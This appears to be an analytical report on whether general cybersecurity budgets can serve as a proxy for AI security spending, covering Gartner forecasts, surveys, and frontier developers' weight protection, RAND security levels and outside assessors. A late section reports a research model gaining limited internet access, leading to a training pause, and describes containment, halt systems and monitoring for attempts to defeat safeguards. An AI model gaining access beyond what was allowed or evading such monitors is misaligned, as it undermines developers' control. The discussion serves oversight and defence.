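| All information security (billions of US dollars) | 217.9 | 247.5 | 276.1 |
| Securing AI as a part of the total | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The 2025 figures are calculated from the 2026 figures and their growth rates. The 2026 share is 1.2% if calculated with the older total of $240 billion that Gartner published in July 2025.

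AI security's share of total cybersecurity spending grows by more than half in a year, whichever total an analyst uses. If AI security spending grew from its 2025 amount in line with the total, it would reach $1.96 billion in 2027, 59% below Gartner's forecast. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth* gives $16.4 billion for 2030, which would be 4.4% of that year's total, or about six times the 2025 share.

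Forecasts for young markets are often wrong. For AI security's share of cybersecurity spending to stay at its 2025 level, customers would have to spend only $1.76 billion on securing AI in 2026, which would make Gartner's forecast of $2.84 billion 61% too high. An error that large is possible, since the combined revenue of Britain's specialist AI security firms barely changed between the government's two counts. But those revenue figures leave out the large suppliers, which can add an AI security product to a customer's existing contract.

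AI security spending still grows faster than the whole security budget when shared costs are included, at least under the proportional rule and as long as AI's share of the IT budget keeps rising. This addresses the better objection that Gartner's figure covers only products, and that shared costs might keep a fuller measure stable. If the firm with a $10 million security budget, $1 million of it AI-specific, follows the worldwide growth rates, its AI-specific spending rises to $1.83 million and its security budget to $11.36 million. If its AI spending also grows by 47%, the worldwide rate in Gartner (2026), and the rest of its IT spending by 5%, AI goes from 20% of the IT budget to 26%. Under the proportional rule, its AI security spending then rises from $2.8 million to $4.3 million, or by 54%, compared with 13.6% for the whole security budget.

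Tracking only the controls that AI breaches tend to expose, such as identity and access management, doesn't help either. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects spending on identity and access management to grow by 8.6% in 2027, more slowly than total security spending.

The series also has a break in June 2026, when Gartner started counting products for securing AI and raised its forecast of total security spending in 2030 by $19.5 billion. According to Software Strategies Blog, the forecast for the segment containing the new products rose by $20.3 billion, while the forecasts for all other segments fell by a combined $0.8 billion or so. Anyone comparing editions from before and after the break would mistake a change in definition for a change in spending. Comparing the July 2025 figure for 2025 with the latest figure for 2026 gives growth of 16.2% instead of 13.6%.

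### Do bigger security budgets mean more AI security?

Testing whether cybersecurity budgets track AI security spending requires both amounts for the same organisations, and the surveys analysts usually cite don't publish them. ISG and BCG asked about security budgets and about protections for AI, but not what the protections cost. The Felicis survey gives dollar ranges for AI security budgets but not total security budgets.

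Figures for countries are no better. Gartner forecasts that Australia will spend 7.6 billion Australian dollars on information security in 2026, with no separate figure for AI. Multiplying that by the worldwide share of 1.1% gives about 87 million Australian dollars for securing AI. But this assumes that every country spends the same share of its security budget on securing AI, so countries would rank exactly as they do on general cybersecurity spending. The resulting table can't be evidence that the ranking is right for AI security.

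General cybersecurity spending and AI security spending must be linked to some extent, because large organisations spend more on nearly everything. But the general figure is only a useful proxy if it can also rank organisations that are closer in size. That depends on how much *k*, the ratio of AI security to general cybersecurity spending, differs between them. If one firm's cybersecurity budget is *R* times another's, the first firm also spends more on AI security unless the second firm's *k* is at least *R* times as high.

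Nobody has measured the spread of *k*, but a guess shows what is at stake. Let *k* be unrelated to the size of the budget, with about two-thirds of firms within a factor of three of the typical value, and let its logarithm follow a bell curve. The chance that the security budgets put two firms in the right order is then

Φ(ln *R* / (√2 × ln 3))

where Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve below a point.

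| Ratio of the two security budgets | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

When two insurers' cybersecurity budgets differ by a fifth, comparing them is hardly better than chance at predicting which insurer spends more on AI security. AI security spending among firms with similar budgets could well vary more than this suggests, since many firms seem to have no AI-specific protection.

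Security budgets also may not follow AI risk. Muncaster quotes IANS's conclusion that the two organisational factors that matter most for budget growth are ownership and financial performance. Security budgets rose at 71% of companies backed by venture capital, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones. Two firms with the same chatbot and the same kind of customer data could therefore have quite different security budgets because one had a poor financial year.

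BCG reports that security chiefs who had adopted more controls for AI were far less likely to report serious harm from leaks into AI tools or from attacks on AI. This correlation links the controls to results, not to the size of the budget. BCG and ISG could probably come closer to testing the link with spending by using answers they already hold to check whether respondents with fast-growing budgets also have more protection for AI. That would still compare budget growth with the adoption of controls, neither of which measures the amount spent.

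### What else raises the total

General cybersecurity spending can also rise without protecting any AI system, and the largest suspect is AI for cybersecurity. The "AI cybersecurity" line in Gartner's forecast of AI spending, which combines AI-amplified security with securing AI, goes from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026. Taking out the securing of AI and setting the remainder against total security spending gives this breakdown:

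| Part of worldwide security spending (billions of US dollars) | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-amplified security | 24.4 | 48.5 | +24.1 |
| Securing AI | 1.5 | 2.8 | +1.3 |
| Everything else | 192.0 | 196.2 | +4.2 |
| Total | 217.9 | 247.5 | +29.6 |

Securing AI makes up about 4% of the year's $30 billion growth in total cybersecurity spending, so it would be badly wrong to credit much of that growth to AI security.

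Much of the $24 billion attributed to AI for cybersecurity may be existing spending under a new label, so it shouldn't be counted as $24 billion of added spending. When a supplier builds AI into a firewall and charges the same price, the whole price moves from "everything else" to "AI-amplified", and the total doesn't change. The total rises only if customers buy something extra or pay more. If the supplier raises a customer's bill from $400,000 to $460,000 for the AI features, general cybersecurity spending goes up by $60,000, but the customer's own AI may be no safer. The split between new and relabeled spending can't be determined from Gartner's published figures.

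Surveys suggest that spending on AI for cybersecurity is not negligible. Fast Company Middle East's *95% of companies are boosting cyber budgets* describes a survey of 750 IT decision-makers by the security company Exabeam. AI and automation were the top source of budget growth, at 44%, while companies' own adoption of AI came to 32%. Muncaster reports that 69% of security chiefs in the IANS survey named AI as a use for new money. Jones highlights two areas of AI spending from the same survey. One is automating security operations, which is AI for cybersecurity, and the other is better identity management, which could be either that or security for AI. KPMG's respondents expected AI to make the most difference in detecting and stopping threats, with fraud prevention at the top.

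*The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reports a survey of 100 security chiefs for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of these, 87% expected higher spending in 2027, mainly because attackers use AI and because their organizations' own AI gives attackers more to target. Automating security operations received the most first-place votes, though some teams ranked securing their own AI first. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* describes a similar mix of motives at large companies, which plan to spend more on monitoring how employees use AI and on AI models that find vulnerabilities.

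Fear of AI-assisted attacks can raise budgets even at a company with no AI of its own. In a follow-up to its breach study, IBM reports that 85% of organisations planned to increase security spending after learning what the most advanced models could do in an attack. In the main study, 64% planned an increase after a breach.

Some of the other influences on the total are unrelated to AI but large enough to hide changes in AI security spending. The 2026 total grows by 12.7% at constant exchange rates and by 13.6% in dollars, so currency movements add about $2 billion, more than the growth in spending on securing AI. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner attributes some of the growth in firewall spending to suppliers passing on the price of memory chips. Between June and September 2026, Gartner lowered its total for the year by $1.4 billion, half of what it expects customers to spend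 on securing AI.

Subtracting AI-amplified security from the total makes it a worse proxy for the trend in AI security spending. The remainder grows by about 3% in 2026 and then shrinks to 13% below its 2025 level by 2030, while spending on securing AI grows more than tenfold. The subtraction is also too crude because it can remove spending that helps secure AI. For example, a company may use an identity system with built-in AI to control its agents.

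Spending on AI-amplified security tracks spending on securing AI more closely than the general figure does. It grows 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2027, compared with 3.1-fold for securing AI. Using it as the proxy would overestimate Gartner's 2027 figure for securing AI by 8%, while using the general total would underestimate it by 59%. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner Forecasts Agentic AI Will Overtake Chatbot Spending by 2027* (2026) relays an earlier Gartner forecast in which the two grow at nearly the same yearly rates, 74% and 72%. This similarity is weak evidence for the proxy, however, because both series come from the same company and may share assumptions about how fast customers adopt AI.

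### When other security spending pays for AI security

Spending on AI security can grow quickly while the general security budget stays flat. For example, a manufacturer might spend $10 million on security in each of two years. In the first, $200,000 of that goes to protecting AI. In the second, it triples that amount to $600,000 and covers the extra $400,000 by dropping an old intrusion-detection system and hiring fewer contractors.

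Many companies could move money to AI security without raising their total security budget. Muncaster reports that 55% of the security chiefs in the IANS survey had kept their budgets flat or cut them, even though AI was the favourite use for any new money. Help Net Security reports a similar pattern in RH-ISAC's retail and hospitality benchmark. Most organisations expected to invest more in AI-related initiatives, but a large share saw no meaningful effect on total security spending, others were moving money from elsewhere, and only a smaller group expected a bigger budget as a result. "AI-related" again includes AI for cybersecurity, so these answers show that some organisations reallocate money, but not how much of it goes to protecting AI.

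Alspach (2026), in *‘Not One’ CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI*, quotes Chris Schueler, head of the security services company Cyderes, who spent three months asking every security chief he met what extra budget they had for securing AI. None had any. Schueler wants companies to set aside part of each AI investment for security, and his company could benefit from that spending. The answers he got could also have a less alarming explanation, which is that the money for protecting AI sits in an IT or product budget that the security chief doesn't control. In *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*, Alspach (2026) reports that Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security expects increases to start in 2027, once companies know better how they will use AI. Until then, Brickhouse says, many teams are spending their money on preventing the most catastrophic outcomes.

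THE Journal's *AI Security Spend Surges While Traditional Security Budgets Shrink* (2025) cites a survey for Thales and describes a shift in spending from traditional security to AI security as already under way. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that 73% of organisations in a Thales survey were investing in AI-specific security tools, either with new money or by moving existing resources, so not all of the investment came out of other security spending.

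Worldwide, reallocation can't fully explain the growth in AI security spending, because total security spending is growing by far more. The product categories in decline are also small. Gartner expects spending on network access control and intrusion detection to fall by a combined $0.2 billion or so in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog, while spending on securing AI grows by almost $2 billion. In a single company with a flat budget, though, reallocation may be the only source of money for AI security, and the general figure won't show the change.

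### Verdicts on amount, trend and ranking

The general figure sets only an upper limit on the amount spent on AI security. Multiplying the 2026 total by 1.1% gives $2.8 billion, but only because the 1.1% was calculated from Gartner's $2.8 billion. Multiplying the total by AI's share of IT spending gives about $109 billion. The total gives no basis for choosing between these results. A survey could change this conclusion if organisations reported both their total security budget and their AI security spending, using one stated rule for shared costs, and if most of the ratios between the two fell within, say, a factor of two of each other.

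General cybersecurity spending is a poor guide to the trend in AI security spending for now, because it is growing much more slowly than direct forecasts suggest AI security spending will. It would become a usable guide if the two figures grew at nearly the same rate for two or three years. Gartner doesn't expect that soon. Its figures for securing AI imply growth of about 46% a year between 2028 and 2030, while it forecasts that growth in total security spending will slow to 9.9% by the end of that period. The growth rates would converge sooner if Gartner made a large downward revision to its figures for securing AI.

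No one has tested whether ranking organisations by security budget also ranks them by spending on AI security. It probably does when one budget is many times another, but probably doesn't when the budgets are close or when the organisations use AI very differently, as an insurer and a company that trains its own frontier models do. Matched figures for each firm would settle the question if they showed that firms with larger security budgets also spend more on protecting AI, after allowing for their size and how much AI they use. If the link disappeared after allowing for size, the ranking would reflect how big the companies are.

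## Security spending at companies that build the most capable models

The usual cybersecurity benchmarks come from surveys of banks, retailers, hospitals and manufacturers. They are a poor fit for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, partly because a frontier developer's biggest cost is computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.0 billion, of which 53% went to computing and infrastructure.

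### What 10% means at two companies

Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million a year on IT and 10% of that, or $10 million, on security. It uses the security money to protect 5,000 laptops, a few hundred applications and its customer records. If the company doubles in size, it will have roughly twice as many laptops and applications to protect, so it is reasonable to guess that it will need twice the security budget.

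Suppose a frontier developer spends $200 million a year on office IT and $10 billion on computing for its models. Estimating its security spending as 10% of office IT gives $20 million, while using 10% of the computing bill gives $1 billion. If the developer then rents twice as many chips to train its next model, the larger estimate rises to $2 billion. More computers give attackers more places to break in, but the developer may still have only one new set of weights to guard. If chip rents halve instead, the estimate falls to $500 million, although the weights are just as attractive to thieves.

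A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A single theft could therefore take much of what the company's spending on computing paid for, regardless of how many machines or users it has.

Anthropic's growth shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports computing costs of $5.6 billion and revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports revenue of $376 million and computing costs of $2.51 per dollar of revenue for the first quarter of 2025. The last two rows of this table apply averages from the 2025 IANS survey, in which security averaged 10.9% of IT spending and 0.69% of revenue.

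| | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $376 million | $11.6 billion | 31-fold |
| Computing | $944 million | $5.6 billion | 6-fold |
| Security at 10.9% of computing | $103 million | $610 million | 6-fold |
| Security at 0.69% of revenue | $2.6 million | $80 million | 31-fold |

The two benchmarks come from the same survey, but their results differ by a factor of 40 in the earlier quarter and nearly 8 in the later one. They also imply different growth rates for security spending, and neither measures what Anthropic actually spent.

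### What the companies disclose

Frontier developers don't appear to publish yearly totals for their security spending. They do publish scattered staffing targets, rewards and promises.

The most useful figure is a staffing estimate from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which sets stricter security standards for more dangerous models. For the standard it calls ASL-3, Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It put that standard into effect for a new model in May 2025, but the range is an expectation, not a count of the people who did the work. Anthropic (2026) has since issued a new version of the policy, so the range shouldn't be quoted as current either.

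The share of staff who work on security is also very different from security's share of spending. If a developer has 4,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, and 5–10% of them work on security, they cost $100 million to $200 million a year. That is only 0.5–1% of a $20 billion computing bill.

US rules require a prospectus, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) for its planned listing, to describe major risks, but they don't require a separate line for security spending in either a prospectus or an annual report. Some of Anthropic's security cost is probably included in its rent anyway, since Forlini reports that the company rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has begun leasing data centres that outside partners will manage.

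Bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, give exact but small spending figures. Google said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products over about two years, roughly the cost of one engineer. OpenAI raised its maximum reward for an exceptional report from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but its total spending can't be calculated without knowing how many reports it paid for. Even a full total would leave out the cost of the engineers who check the reports and fix the flaws.

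Announced programmes are larger but were not designed to fund AI security. In August 2021, Google promised to spend $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years and Microsoft promised $20 billion. Both companies now train large models, but the promises predate the current AI boom and include security products for customers. In 2023, OpenAI launched a $1 million cybersecurity grant programme, mainly to help defenders use AI, so it counts as AI for cybersecurity rather than security for AI.

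### RAND's five security levels

With so little information on spending, much of the discussion about frontier developers concerns how well they should protect their weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND. Each of its five levels describes the strongest attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop:

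| Level | Attackers | People and time | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
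| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years | Up to $1 billion |

The last column shows what an attacker might spend, not what the defence costs. The attackers' budget grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, but the defender's budget doesn't necessarily have to grow by as much.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes part of what the top security level would involve. The developer would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Model weights would stay in isolated areas of that network, where computers run only approved code. Buildings would follow a US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals. Staff vetting would have five grades, and two people would have to approve critical operations on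 the models.

Few of these costs would show up in a security department's budget. Shielded walls are part of a building, and better-protected chips may cost more. Some of the burden isn't spending. The draft calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the areas that hold weights. Copying 2 terabytes takes a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second, but nearly eight months at 100 kilobytes a second. The inconvenience of such a limit might be a greater burden than the price of the equipment. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites may become infeasible.

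Algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind better models, are also worth stealing, and a later RAND report extends the scale to cover them. A developer can keep weights in a few places, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Protecting them could affect how the whole company works, which makes the cost even harder to separate from ordinary business costs.

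### The cost of reaching a level

Published dollar estimates for the higher security levels are scarce. An essay in *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection from the US think tank IFP, argues that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities, and companies would help run them.

That figure covers whole data centres, not just their security. If a secure data centre cost $30 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power cost $25 billion, security would add $5 billion, or $500 million a year over ten years. That is a sixtieth of the headline figure. These numbers are invented, and the real premium could be much larger or smaller. The essay proposes starting with small pilot facilities, so most of the money would be spent later, if at all.

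The 2026 draft could support a better estimate. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to a US government catalogue of security controls, so an analyst could price each addition separately. The total would still understate the full cost of SL5, because this version concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead and leaves out many others they would need.

Even a perfect estimate of what it would cost to reach SL5 wouldn't show what a company actually spent in a particular year, and the company may never reach that level. Subtracting past spending from the estimate wouldn't give the remaining cost, because some of that money will have gone on things SL5 doesn't require. Developers' current security levels are also uncertain. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker has to estimate them because they aren't publicly stated.

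A developer's spending can also rise years before its security level does. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that followed this plan might pay for shielded buildings in 2027 and stay at a lower level until 2029.

A developer could also decide that a high security level isn't worth the cost. IFP argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a break-in and risk falling behind if they invest heavily in security while their rivals don't. IFP wrote that Google DeepMind at the time planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. If IFP's reasoning is right, developers will probably choose to spend far less than SL5 would cost.

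### Containment as a border case

Some of the most expensive recent security measures at frontier developers protect against the developers' own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains models during training. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

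The definitions used so far would put this spending under AI safety, since the risk came from the model's own behaviour. But cutting a training network off from the internet also makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights, and the SL5 draft requires the same kind of separation to keep out foreign states. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as a form of insider threat. They say defences against it overlap substantially with defences against states.

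The isolated network is therefore a shared cost of security and safety. If OpenAI would have built it anyway to stop thieves, only the extra features for containing models count as safety spending. The halt system is more clearly a safety cost, though it could also stop an agent that an attacker had hijacked.

Whether monitoring counts as security, for example, can greatly change a developer's total. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated systems that check models' activity for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though the share varies substantially between tasks. At that rate, a developer that spends $2 billion a year running the models it monitors would spend about $400 million on monitoring. The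 security workforce in the staffing example cost at most $200 million, so including monitoring would at least triple the total.

The cost of pauses is even harder to count. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. If a developer pays $30 million a day to rent training computers and a third of them sit idle for 11 days, it loses $110 million in computing. Its accounts would show the usual rent and no extra spending on security or safety.

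### Whether outside assessors could check the figures

Outside assessors now work inside two of the leading developers, though both companies can redact parts of their reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will host such evaluators even if its rivals don't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

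These groups specialise in studying models, and access to a model or research staff doesn't reveal what a company pays for security. To verify a total, they would need payroll records, supplier contracts and computing bills, as well as a rule for dividing shared costs. An accounting firm would be better at adding up the money, but it might not know which engineers protect model weights or whether an isolated network was built for security or safety. Technical assessors could decide which costs count as security spending, and accountants could check the amounts.

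Assessors could start with figures that are easier to check than total security spending. They could compare a claim that 8% of employees work on security with the staff list and a sample of job descriptions, and check a claimed 20% computing overhead for monitoring against computing logs. To limit what attackers learn, a developer could publish only a broad range for its company-wide total, such as $200 million to $400 million.

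Assessors could also test the protection directly, for example by trying to send a large file out of a network that is supposed to block it. Such a test would be better evidence of whether the weights are safe than an audited budget. RAND reviewed security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care for lessons that could apply to AI. These regimes enforce common security standards because the bodies that set them up believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. If governments took the same approach to frontier developers, inspectors would need to check whether controls work, which they could do without knowing what the controls cost.
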